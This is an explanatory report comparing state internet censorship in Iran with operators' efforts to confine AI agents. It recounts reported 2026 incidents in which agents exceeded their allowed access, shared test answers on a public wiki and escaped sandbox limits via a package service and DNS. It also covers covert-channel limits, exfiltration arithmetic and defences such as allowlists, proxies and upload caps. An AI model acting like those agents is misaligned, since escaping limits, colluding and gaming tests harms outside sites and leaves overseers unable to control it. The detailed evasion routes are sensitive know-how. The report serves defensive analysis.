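Exceptions for a few did not save many of the businesses that needed the public online, because an open connection is of little use to a shop whose customers don't have one. About 10 million Iranians depend on the digital economy, and IODA reported in the spring that online retail had collapsed despite Internet Pro.

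Other losses are harder to measure in money. In June 2025, people fleeing Tehran and other cities got lost because Google Maps and satellite positioning were unreliable. The authorities also blocked the text messages that foreign apps use to verify new accounts, and many people switched to government-approved messengers with known security weaknesses. During the 2026 war, families could not find out whether relatives were safe, and some people paid very high prices for data on a black market.

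Filterwatch reports that online businesses had an "economic resilience threshold" of 20 days, and explains the January list partly as a response to that limit. The spring shutdown still lasted 86 days by Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka's count, more than four times the supposed threshold. War had made control more important to the government. Madory suggests that the growing list of exceptions also relieved pressure to end the shutdown, since the people best placed to complain could get back online. An allowlist with exemptions may therefore last longer than a complete block, even if the total harm is still large.

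### Iran since the spring

Access to the global internet returned on 26 May, and millions of people were reconnecting in early June, according to New Lines Magazine's *Iran’s Internet Blackout Was Decades in the Making*. Later in June, Habibinia (2026) reported in *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* that connections were slower than before and users could hardly reach Instagram or TikTok even with a VPN.

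By September the government was openly divided. Vesti.az's *Власти Ирана раскритиковали блокировки интернета*, citing the Iranian news agency Tasnim, reports that the authorities had restored internet access to its level before the latest restrictions. It also quotes First Vice-President Mohammad Reza Aref as saying that filtering was ineffective and that widespread VPN use had weakened the state's control over online security, with consequences in the recent wars.

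Others in the government still wanted tighter control. RFE/RL's *Iran Moves To Tighten Grip On The Internet With New Bill* describes a draft law that would increase censorship and limit access. In October, *Iran Regime Revives Internet Control Plan as Power Struggle Deepens* (Aslani, 2026) reported a revived plan with more surveillance and identity checks. On 1 December, *Iran's Internet* (Novak, 2026) reported that prices were rising, connections were still restricted and the black market for VPNs was thriving. Aslani's and Novak's articles appeared on Iran News Update, a site hostile to the government, but Aref's complaint supports their account of routine VPN use.

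## What have AI agents done at the edge of their allowed networks?

Most of the traffic that leaked out of Iran in 2025 and 2026 probably went through access the state had granted on purpose. Several incidents with AI agents in 2026 similarly started at a service the operator had left open because the agents needed it for their work. The best-documented incidents happened while companies and a government institute were training or testing models, often with some safeguards switched off.

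### From a package service to Hugging Face

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI agents misused an internal package service and later broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had left the package service reachable so that the agents could install software.

The agents first messaged one another through the package service on 12 May, according to OpenAI's technical report. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed such messages and forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test responsible did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the package service. The next day, responders found that the agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service offline and closed the routes they knew about. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and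 the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of that response did not yet know about the messages or understand their significance. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a day later.

The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about separate activity inside OpenAI's network led investigators to the agents. The investigators connected the agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, about eight weeks after the first internal sighting, and OpenAI disclosed the connection a day later. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

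The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained limited internal data. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. It stopped the tests, and by 25 July it had halted all training and use of the main model involved.

METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risks, reviewed the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they counted 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and that 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The review mostly covered the week of 7 to 13 July, so its counts leave out much of the activity in May and June. Three researchers spent a total of six days on site and took no payment. David Krueger, an AI researcher in Montreal, still doubted their independence because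 such groups depend on OpenAI's goodwill for future access.

### A German wiki and other public sites

In May and June, OpenAI agents used DSEWiki, a nearly dormant German programming wiki, to share test answers and advice about getting around restrictions.

Published counts of this activity differ. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, gives more than 15,000 edits. ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* gives nearly 17,000 identified agent edits and about 18,000 posts. These probably describe the same activity, since 17,000 is more than 15,000 and one edit can contain several posts. The agents signed with about 3,700 different names, but one agent could use several names, so this may not match the number of agents.

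Reports also differ on whether the activity lasted six weeks or two months. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) says that agents began posting on the German wiki on 24 May, stopped on 22 June and returned briefly on 1 and 2 July. That is just under six weeks, which matches the figure in *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*. "Two months" seems to refer loosely to May and June. About 13,000 of the edits came in the week from 16 June.

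Several people noticed the activity at different times, and the evidence for some of the dates is much better than for others.

| When, in 2026 | Who noticed | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 June | A volunteer moderator, who removed the posts as spam | The researchers' timeline |
| By about 22 June | Probably OpenAI staff | Posting stopped abruptly after visits linked to known OpenAI web addresses |
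| Some weeks before 4 September | OpenAI officials | Anonymous sources quoted by Reuters |
| Late August | Independent researchers in the Nightingale collective, who were searching for stray agents | The researchers' own account |

Stanciuc writes that nobody noticed until late August, but the same article describes moderators deleting pages in June. More accurately, nobody outside OpenAI is known to have recognised what the posts were until late August. The second and third rows can both be true if the staff who stopped the agents in June did not tell senior officials.

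OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it on 4 September. Reuters' sources said that people inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. An OpenAI spokesperson said claims that the legal team had discouraged an investigation were "false". In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had considered the wiki activity similar to misbehaviour it had already disclosed, and that the field had no clear standard for reporting such cases. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company did not say when it had learned of the activity. The European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not give the date, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company met the European deadline of 15 days for serious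 incidents or two days for the most severe.

The researchers first linked the posts to OpenAI through circumstantial evidence. About half the accounts had names that referred to the company, and about 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI uses. The Next Web pointed out that anyone can choose such a name and that Microsoft has many other customers. OpenAI later confirmed the link for the German wiki, but not for most of the other sites where people have since reported agent activity. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reported at least 12 of these sites on 9 September. A day later, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that one volunteer group had traced 14 or more. By then, the original researchers had added ten to their own report. Most of the finds consisted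 of a handful of posts, and much of the evidence had no independent confirmation.

In October, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that OpenAI agents had made unapproved edits to its sites and had tried and failed to misuse a public note-taking tool. Most of the edits were tests on practice pages that ordinary readers don't see, according to InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026). Greig's *Wikimedia Foundation* (2026) reports that the foundation found no evidence of theft or of coordination between agents. The foundation did find millions of automated requests, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May. It started looking only after others had published their findings, and it complained about how much work this took.

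### Cyber tests with open internet access

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in July, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, most seriously by trying to get malicious code into a public software project.

The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July. AISI discovered it when its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Tor traffic is unusual on a research network, so an alarm about it is much more likely to be real than an alarm about an upload to GitHub. The monitoring was general-purpose, though, and AISI was not monitoring the exercise itself in real time. A volunteer maintainer of the software project rejected the malicious code. AISI's *Incident Report* says that the institute found no resulting real-world harm, but that the margin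 was narrow in several cases.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access for downloading tools, so they did not escape a sandbox or get past an allowlist. It had not told them how they could use that access, and it had switched off the model developers' filters against cyber misuse.

In a separate test meant to run offline, OpenAI models broke into a real website because Irregular, a security testing company, had mistakenly left the internet connected. OpenAI (2026) says Irregular told it about the break-in on 29 July, paused the tests and found no impact beyond the site's own data. Neither case shows much about how well filters work, because neither group of agents had a filter that separated real targets from simulated ones.

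### Name lookups in September

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training used DNS lookups, which still worked inside its sandbox, to exchange messages with an outside chatbot.

This was an early test of the monitoring OpenAI had expanded after July. An alert went out about 12 minutes after the first successful exchange, and a person acknowledged it within another three minutes. But the run continued for over two and a half hours after the alert, according to CircleID's *OpenAI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions Through DNS*. An automatic shutdown failed, and staff were unsure whether to end the run. OpenAI's August report had said responders should pause an activity if they could not determine within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

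The agent sent 14 questions containing clues from its research task, and there is no report of wider damage. A later review found other outside lookups that had not triggered alerts of the expected severity. OpenAI paused all use of its most capable models with tools, including training and testing.

In September, OpenAI knew of the outside contact within minutes, whereas in July it had taken a week to learn that its agents had broken into another company. But people still had to decide what the alert meant before stopping the agent.

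### Openings that also appear in the censorship record

The agents' use of the German wiki closely resembles what happened in Iran in June 2025, when people used GitHub to discuss ways around the internet shutdown. In both cases, a filter allowed access to a site where anyone could write, and the people or agents behind the filter used that site to help each other.

The two sites stayed open for different reasons. China and Iran tolerated GitHub because so many programmers needed it, but the German wiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous ten years. Blocking it would have done OpenAI almost no harm, so *H* in the collateral damage inequality was close to zero. The wiki stayed reachable because the agents could browse the web and OpenAI had not specifically blocked it. When an operator permits general web access, even an unpopular site can serve as an exit. A short allowlist would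 have excluded this wiki, though it might well have included GitHub.

The package service, by contrast, served many agents at once and had internet access that they lacked. CDNs that allowed domain fronting were in a similar position, as were the Iranians who shared their unfiltered connections during the 2026 shutdown. In each case, the filter allowed traffic through an intermediary that could reach more of the internet than its users could.

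OpenAI also owned its intermediary, as Google and Amazon owned theirs in 2018, so it could inspect, restrict or remove the service. It removed the service from that research system after the Hugging Face attack. Yet the misuse went on for about two months. Ownership made the problem easier to fix once the right people understood it, but did not help them notice it sooner.

OpenAI's sandbox left DNS lookups open because other functions depended on them. Psiphon likewise got through Iran's June 2025 shutdown partly on channels that the authorities had left open for other purposes. Iran restricted DNS lookups more tightly than OpenAI's sandbox did, at least on the one network that Anonymous and colleagues tested.

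In July, agents also stored data in a stranger's account on an outside storage platform, using access details that were already exposed. CloudTransport and Skyhook used cloud storage too, but through accounts that their users or operators had opened.

Censorship evasion offers little precedent for taking over a permitted service, as OpenAI's agents did with the package service. Fifield, Signal and Tor's developers rented space from the companies whose services they used and sometimes argued with them about the terms, but they did not break into those services. The best-known attack on a permitted platform in the history of internet censorship was the 2015 flooding of GitHub with traffic, which Citizen Lab attributed to the Chinese government.

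Censorship evasion is also only a partial precedent for cooperation between separate agents. People evading censorship have always helped one another, but they knew they had a common purpose, whereas OpenAI had given its agents separate tasks and meant to keep most of them apart. In AISI's exercise, one agent left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents found and used them. One of OpenAI's models used an access token left behind by another company's agent. But on Wikimedia's note-taking tool, agents wrote notes about their tasks, and the foundation found no sign that other agents acted on them.

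### How often, and under which safeguards

These cases show that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it is. For most of them, nobody has published how many agents had the same opportunity and did not take it. The wiki edits could be counted because they were public. If an agent put data in a private account on a permitted service, outside researchers would have no public record of it.

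Unlike the others, AISI published the number of runs. It reported 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. These fractions should not be read as failure rates for the two models, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity, and later agents built on what earlier ones had left. Some prompts also wrongly led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

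Task difficulty seems to matter a great deal. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) in the test behind the Hugging Face attack, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to join the exchange. An operator whose agents do short, solvable jobs might therefore see much less of this behavior, though nobody has published a comparison from ordinary use.

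Production safeguards may make an even larger difference. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during the same cyber exercise. In preliminary experiments, the rate was more than a hundred times lower with the instructions and surrounding software OpenAI uses in its products than with the lighter setup it uses for research models. OpenAI also found that its product's automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs OpenAI examined.

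This is encouraging, but it comes from the company that makes the products, and an operator can't work out the expected rate from a ratio alone. If one run in ten had led to a compromise before, one in 1,000 might do so afterwards, and an operator with 100,000 comparable runs would still have about 100 compromises. The test also measured break-ins, so the hundredfold improvement may not apply when an agent leaks a private file by posting it to a site it has permission to use, since that compromises no infrastructure.

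## Where does the comparison with censorship break down?

After OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, it removed the package service they had misused and halted the main model involved. A state cannot do that to its population. People behind a national firewall own their devices, choose their own software and can keep trying for years. An operator controls the machine as well as the filter, which gives it several advantages over a censor. But a single failure can also harm an operator much more than it would harm a censor.

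### What the operator controls

An operator can make its own sandbox trust its certificate and then decrypt and log every request, whereas few censors can make a whole population's devices trust theirs.

It can also watch what the agent does before any data reaches the network. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents on scientific computing clusters. Software on each machine records the agent's system calls, which are requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or start a connection. A central service compares these calls with a list of the files, tools, destinations and data volumes that the task needs. If the agent breaks the rules, the system can slow it down, suspend it, or end the job and revoke its credentials.

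The system detected all four kinds of attack the researchers built, with a median delay of less than a second. The rules about permitted behaviour alone caught 75% of attacks, and adding known attack patterns raised this to 100%. The test shows that an operator can monitor agents this closely, but because the same team wrote the attacks and the defence, it doesn't show how well the system would resist an opponent who had studied it.

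An operator also decides which secrets enter the sandbox, whereas a government can't choose what a protester has just filmed at a march. Many operators waste this advantage, though. Li and colleagues point out that an agent running under a researcher's account can open everything the researcher can. If the researcher works on three projects, an agent meant for one of them can read the data from all three.

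An operator also loses less than a censor does by removing a service. Iran's shutdowns hurt a whole economy, while an operator that removes a code host from its allowlist loses only the work that depended on it. The operator's developers may complain, as China's did when GitHub was blocked, but there are fewer of them and the operator can offer them a substitute.

### One leak may be enough

A censor can let some evasion through and still achieve most of what it wants. If only a tenth of the people who want a banned news site can reach it, the state has greatly reduced the site's audience. But an operator guarding an agent's access key has failed once the key gets out, unless the operator notices in time to cancel it. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement*, a survey of covert channels, distinguishes systems that a small, fixed leak can compromise from those that only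 a fast, continuing leak can compromise. A system protecting an access key is the first kind, and a national firewall is closer to the second.

Suppose a filter stops each attempted leak with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If the operator stops the agent at its first blocked attempt, the chance of a leak falls to 10%, because the agent can leak data only if its first attempt succeeds. Censors rarely have this advantage. But if ten agents each make one attempt at the same moment, the chance is 65% again. Stopping agents is therefore much less effective when many of them run in parallel, or when staff take hours to act on an alarm.

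Agents can also divide up a leak. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes one ten-thousandth of a model from each, finishing before any person can intervene. Li and colleagues warn that one agent could leave data in shared storage for another to send out, so that neither looks suspicious by itself.

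Agents also have an advantage in technical skill. Iran's allowlist worked best against people who did not know how to set up a relay, whereas every copy of a capable model has much the same broad technical knowledge. But millions of people behind a firewall want to reach blocked sites, while an agent with a solvable task may have no reason to try.

### Who receives the data?

People evading censorship usually have help outside the country, such as Tor's volunteers or a company that runs relays. An agent may or may not have someone to receive its data, depending on why it is sending the data.

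With prompt injection, the attacker receives the data and can set up an account in advance. Willison (2026) describes a PromptArmor demonstration in which the attacker collected files through an account at the agent's own model provider, which the allowlist had to permit.

An agent acting for its own reasons usually has no outside partner. In the 2026 incidents, the agents mostly found one another or used a public service that would answer anyone. There is no report of an outside accomplice waiting for stolen data. The lack of an accomplice makes some kinds of theft less likely, but anyone who finds a leaked password on a public page can use it, just as one of OpenAI's models used an access token that another company's agent had left behind.

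Human evaders also remember what they have learned. Tor's developers have improved their tools over many years, while an agent may start each run with no memory of the last one. The German wiki and the instructions left during AISI's exercise partly made up for this, because later agents could read what earlier ones had written.

### The confinement problem

Computer scientists studied a closer version of the operator's problem long before national firewalls existed. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. The program must do its job without passing the data to anyone but the customer, not even to the program's owner. Lampson notes that poor work leaves evidence in the program's results, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

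Lampson sorts the possible leaks into three kinds:

- Storage channels, such as a file that the program writes and its owner collects later
- Legitimate channels, such as the bill for running the program, which could have extra information encoded in it
- Covert channels, which are not meant to carry information at all, such as the program's effect on the computer's speed

Most leaks that an allowlist permits are storage channels by this definition. An agent that posts a file to a code host uses the service for its normal purpose, so the operator may have a serious leak without a covert channel.

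The safest rule would forbid a confined program from calling any other program, but Lampson calls this "quite impractical". A weaker rule allows such calls if the other program is trusted not to leak or is also confined. An allowlist breaks the weaker rule whenever it includes a platform where the public can read what an agent posts. For example, the operator can't confine GitHub, and can't trust it not to leak, because even when it works as intended it shows public files to anyone who requests them.

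Lampson thought that designers could block the known channels, but doubted that they would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, a 1975 paper by Steven Lipner concluded that closing covert channels seemed to slow a system down unreasonably. Moskowitz and Kang (1994) argue in *Covert Channels* that many practical high-security systems can never eliminate covert channels. One reason is that reliable software needs to confirm that a message has arrived, and a program can pass information through the timing of the confirmation.

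Lampson's cheaper alternative was to accept some leakage and limit how much a covert channel could carry.

### Volume limits and small secrets

The US Defense Department set numerical guidelines for that idea in its criteria for secure computers, first published in 1983. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, a chapter of the criteria, classes a rate above 100 bits per second as "high", roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time. It lists rates below 1 bit per second as acceptable for most uses, and recommends that systems be able to audit channels faster than 1 bit every ten seconds.

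Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, a later government manual, found the justification for these limits less than satisfactory because the right limit depends on the secret. In one of the manual's examples, a channel carrying 10,000 bits per second would leak about 18 images an hour from a collection of 10,000 satellite images, and an audit would probably detect such a long transfer. In another, a 64-bit encryption key that is valid for eight hours would leak in under 11 minutes at only 0.1 bits per second. The manual suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second for that system, so that the key would expire before it had fully leaked.

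The time a leak takes is the size of the secret divided by the rate of the channel. At 1 bit per second, a 256-bit key takes a little over four minutes to leak. A terabyte of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, is 8 trillion bits and would take about 250,000 years.

Ordinary permitted traffic is much faster than those covert channels. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* roughly estimates that OpenAI produces a terabyte of text a day, and that a team of about 20 AI safety researchers sends out around 0.7 gigabytes, which it rounds up to one. The table lists these two rates alongside the official thresholds. The 100-megabyte file is an adapter, a small add-on that customises a model.

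| Rate | Basis | 256-bit key | 100 MB adapter | 1 TB of weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 bits per second | Official threshold for auditing | 43 minutes | 250 years | 2.5 million years |
| 1 bit per second | Official limit for most uses | 4 minutes | 25 years | 250,000 years |
| 100 bits per second | Official definition of "high" | 2.6 seconds | 93 days | 2,500 years |
| 1 GB per day | Small research team | 0.003 seconds | 2.4 hours | 2.7 years |
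| 1 TB per day | Large AI company | Almost instant | 9 seconds | 1 day |

A limit on outbound data can't be lower than the legitimate traffic, so it protects large assets better than small ones. Even a limit so low that copying out a model's weights would take years would let a key out in the first second. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argued in 2024 that weights might be easier to protect than source code or dissidents' emails because they are so large. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* reported in 2025 that the company had begun to limit outbound traffic for this reason.

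An average rate can also be misleading for short messages. Moskowitz and Kang imagine a channel whose first bit takes 1 unit of time, the second takes 2, the third 4, and so on, doubling each time. Sending *n* bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 units, so the average rate is

*n* / (2ⁿ − 1)

This falls towards zero as *n* grows, so the channel has no capacity by the standard mathematical definition. Yet it delivers a four-bit message perfectly in 15 units. They therefore propose also judging a channel by how quickly and accurately it leaks a short message.

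Researchers have found the same limit in recent work on AI models. A compromised server can hide data in a model's answers by choosing among plausible words. Unlike a censor, the model's owner can rerun the same prompt on a trusted machine and compare the results. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that this check could increase the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days.

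*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tests a newer detector based on such reruns. For one of four models, the detector raised no alarm within 250 answers while a well-informed attacker leaked about 0.03 bits per token (a word or part of a word). Leaking a 256-bit key at that rate would take about 8,400 tokens, or around 30 answers of the average length in the experiment. A terabyte would take about 260 trillion tokens, roughly a year and a half of OpenAI's estimated output.

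Current US guidance no longer sets a universal limit on the rate of covert channels. Under the relevant entry in the federal catalogue of security controls, an organisation looks for covert channels and estimates their maximum rate. Open Security Architecture's *SC-31 Covert Channel Analysis* lists an optional addition, which is to reduce the rate to a value the organisation chooses. According to CSF Tools' *SC-31*, the entry is not in the catalogue's standard sets for low-, moderate- or high-risk systems, so an operator could follow any of those sets without making the estimate.

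### Is data-loss prevention a closer precedent?

Companies have long tried to stop staff and intruders from taking confidential data. This practice, called data-loss prevention, is arguably a better precedent than censorship for controlling AI agents, because an employer owns the computers, issues the accounts and can suspend a suspect. CyberScoop has reported on workplace AI agents as an insider risk.

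The best-documented example is a system that Google has used since 2018. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a way to catch employees who abuse their access and employees who have been tricked by an outsider. An agent might leak data for much the same two reasons. The system learns which documents and databases people in a given role normally open, then flags unusual access. It examines single events because a check for large transfers would miss the theft of one critical file.

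In tests that mixed simulated attacks with real activity at Google, the false positive rate for single events was as low as 0.0003%, about 1/180 of the upper limit Xue and colleagues reported for their proxy detector. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but context probably explains much of the gap. Google knows an employee's team, projects and meetings, while a censor sees only traffic. Kantchelian and colleagues acknowledge that keeping false alarms this rare means missing more attacks.

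The main argument for still using the censorship record is that companies publish much less about determined evaders. *Insight into Insiders and IT* (2018), a survey of insider threats, reported a lack of real data for judging defences. Six years later, Kantchelian and colleagues still found no suitable public dataset. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (2026) tested intrusion detectors on real data from one organisation but could not share it. The existing evidence is not very reassuring. *Root causes, ongoing difficulties, proactive prevention techniques, and emerging trends* (2023) reports that commercial products can stop accidental leaks but may not stop deliberate ones.

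Outsiders can test a national firewall, and evaders have reasons to publish what they learn. As a result, public records show how Snowflake and its censors responded to each other over several years, and what cloud companies did when evaders used their services. These records are more useful than data-loss prevention for understanding how evaders adapt and how outside platforms respond, but data-loss prevention is the better guide to what an operator can monitor and control.

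Methods built for employees also need changes before they suit agents. Google's system ignores some unusual events if several people with similar colleagues do similar things at about the same time, on the assumption that compromising several people is much harder than compromising one. That assumption is unsafe for agents that run the same model and read the same poisoned document. If hundreds of them misbehaved in the same way, this filter could discard the alarms.

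## Which defences held up, and which can an operator of AI agents use?

Operators' controls on AI agents have had much less testing than state internet filters, which governments used on whole populations for years while outsiders measured the results. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of work on securing coding agents, puts only one paper in its category for controlling outbound traffic. For several defences, the best evidence therefore comes from cases where a government or a cloud company tried something similar.

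### Refusing whatever is not on the list

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested an allowlist directly. They gave a small open model a secret key and asked it to summarise a web page containing a planted instruction to send the key to an outside site. With no defences, the agent sent data out in 423 of 480 runs. In 95% of the successful attacks, the summary gave the user no hint of the leak. In 120 runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the attacker's site.

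They then compared defences, with 30 runs of each, on a version of the attack that always worked against an undefended agent.

| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which data got out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Labels marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Hardened prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Labels and hardened prompt | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Allowlist | 100% | 0% |

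The hardened prompt included a rule never to follow instructions from web content, but the model still did so in 20 of 30 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be between about half and four fifths. The allowlist worked even though the agent tried to send the key every time.

But this was an easy test for the filter. The list had only four names, and Lan and colleagues deliberately chose an attacker's domain that no reasonable list would include. A filter that compares names exactly will refuse such a domain every time. The perfect score confirms that the filter was working and that the agent did not get around it. It is no evidence about leaks through permitted domains, because the list contained no code host, package registry or chat service where an outsider could have collected the key. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could go through a legitimate site. In Iran,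 most of the leakage seems to have come through services and people the state had approved.

Before using an allowlist, operators can estimate how much work it will prevent. Davidovich and colleagues checked the reference solutions to their 89 tasks and found that 36 needed something from the network, from 30 domains in all. Their list of 205 domains included only nine of those 30, but the network rule alone made just one task impossible, because permitted sites offered an equivalent for everything else. A long list of developer sites may therefore rule out very little work, but this one also lets an agent send data to 205 domains.

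### Removing the connection

Iran's near-total internet shutdown in January 2026 was the most effective block in the censorship record, and also the crudest. No evasion tool that used ordinary connections is known to have worked during it, though nobody tested the tools.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar cut-off for companies that build the most capable models. SL5, or Security Level 5, is a 2024 RAND report's term for security that could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The draft standard assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion. It prohibits connecting the protected network to any outside network. Systems with access to model weights sit in a further enclosure with a capped outbound link, and anything too large for that link must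 leave on encrypted physical media.

This would be expensive. Companies would have to plan buildings and hardware years ahead, and training across several sites might become infeasible. Data also has to come in from outside, and Thiergart and colleagues say that reliably detecting hostile material in it is an open research problem. Their preliminary draft presents a design but no test results. It leaves measures aimed specifically at misaligned AI to later versions, though many defences against spies would also apply to it.

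An ordinary operator can do this on a smaller scale. If the software that calls the model runs outside the sandbox, the sandbox needs no network connection. Codex denies the agent network access by default. In Davidovich and colleagues' set, the reference solutions to 53 of the 89 tasks needed nothing from the network, and the operator could supply files for many of the others in advance.

### Keeping internal copies of packages

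An internal copy of a package registry can supply those files. Iran and Russia did something comparable on a national scale by replacing foreign services with domestic ones, which made blocking the foreign ones less disruptive.

In the best-known example involving agents, OpenAI ran an internal package service so that its sandboxes would not contact public registries, but flaws in that service became the agents' main route to the internet. The service could reach outside sites and stored files that agents wrote, and many workloads shared one login. In early July, OpenAI removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the requests that agents could make. Within days, agents got out again through a previously unknown flaw.

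An internal copy of the packages that agents use is safer if it is read-only and has no route to the internet. A separate system can fetch and check packages for it. The operator then has to pay for storage and upkeep, and agents have to wait for any package that nobody has fetched yet. A flaw could still let an agent take control of the machine that hosts the copy, but that machine cannot reach the internet either.

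### Decrypting requests and comparing the names

In 2023 tests by Subramani and colleagues, CloudFront and Cloudflare blocked domain fronting every time by checking for mismatched names. An operator's decrypting proxy can read the same names, so it can run the same check.

The proxy should check that the name the agent looked up, the name in the SNI and the name inside the encrypted request match. Requiring a match every time can break legitimate connections, as Amazon found. An operator can avoid most of these failures by accepting a mismatch when every name involved is on the allowlist, since the agent is already allowed to reach them all.

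If the operator exempts a program from decryption, the proxy can't compare the names in that program's traffic. The proxy handles every other request in readable form, so a break-in could expose the traffic of many agents.

Vendors describe decryption in their manuals but offer no measurements of how well their proxies catch mismatches. The evidence that the check works therefore comes from the CDNs. The check also doesn't stop an agent from openly contacting a permitted code host and uploading a private file.

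### Limits by path, method and program

A proxy that reads whole requests can allow one part of a site and block the rest, which China could not do with GitHub. The filter for agents described in GitHub Next's manual, *Agentic Workflow Firewall*, supports path rules only when decryption is on. An ordinary entry that permits a domain also permits all its subdomains.

A filter can also check which program is making the connection. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to prevent AI agents from exfiltrating data* (2026) describes OpenShell, a sandbox that ties each permitted destination to particular programs. A package installer could then reach the package registry while a script the agent had just written could not. NVIDIA calls OpenShell the best tool for the purpose but gives no test results.

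Operators have to work out which paths and programs each task needs, and update the rules when a service changes. Limits on methods take less work but are easy to overrate. In the attack that Lan and colleagues tested, the planted instruction was to request a page with the key in its address. A rule that let agents fetch pages but not submit data would not have stopped that request. A limit on programs has a similar weakness if the agent can give instructions to a permitted program.

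### Restricting agents to the operator's own accounts

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) recommend that a fixed check outside the model examine each request's host, method, path, data volume and tenant (a customer's separate space on a shared cloud service).

In the PromptArmor demonstration, an attacker collected files through an account at the agent's own model provider. This is a good argument for having a proxy discard any key the agent supplies and add the operator's own. With such a proxy, the files should have gone to the operator's account instead.

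Censors couldn't make a foreign code host serve only approved accounts. The closest precedent is Amazon's account check for domain fronting. An operator of AI agents doesn't have Amazon's customer records, so it depends on the controls each service offers. Limiting agents to approved accounts is easier where each customer's resource has its own domain.

Even with a tenant limit, outsiders can read what an agent writes if it can create a public repository or comment on a public project. There is also little evidence that tenant limits work. They would have addressed the weakness in PromptArmor's demonstration, but that is only one case, and nobody seems to have measured their effect.

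### Controlling name lookups

On the one network that researchers tested, Iran restricted DNS lookups more tightly than OpenAI's sandbox did in September 2026. An operator can have the proxy look up only names on the allowlist, so that the sandbox needs no DNS access of its own. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents and defences against them, recommends an allowlist for lookups as well as for connections. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* also calls for controlled lookups, but includes no measurements of attacks or overhead. Davidovich and colleagues' proxy also rechecked the address that each lookup returned, so that a permitted name could not lead the agent to a forbidden internal system.

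The main drawback is that the operator must find and fix programs that expect to do their own lookups. Wildcard entries weaken the control because they cover names the operator has never reviewed. Lan and colleagues did not test lookups, so their perfect result for the allowlist does not apply to lookups.

### Limiting the volume of data

A cap on outbound data protects model weights far better than it protects an access key, because the key is much smaller. Similarly, many people in Iran could still send text in June 2025, when little else got through.

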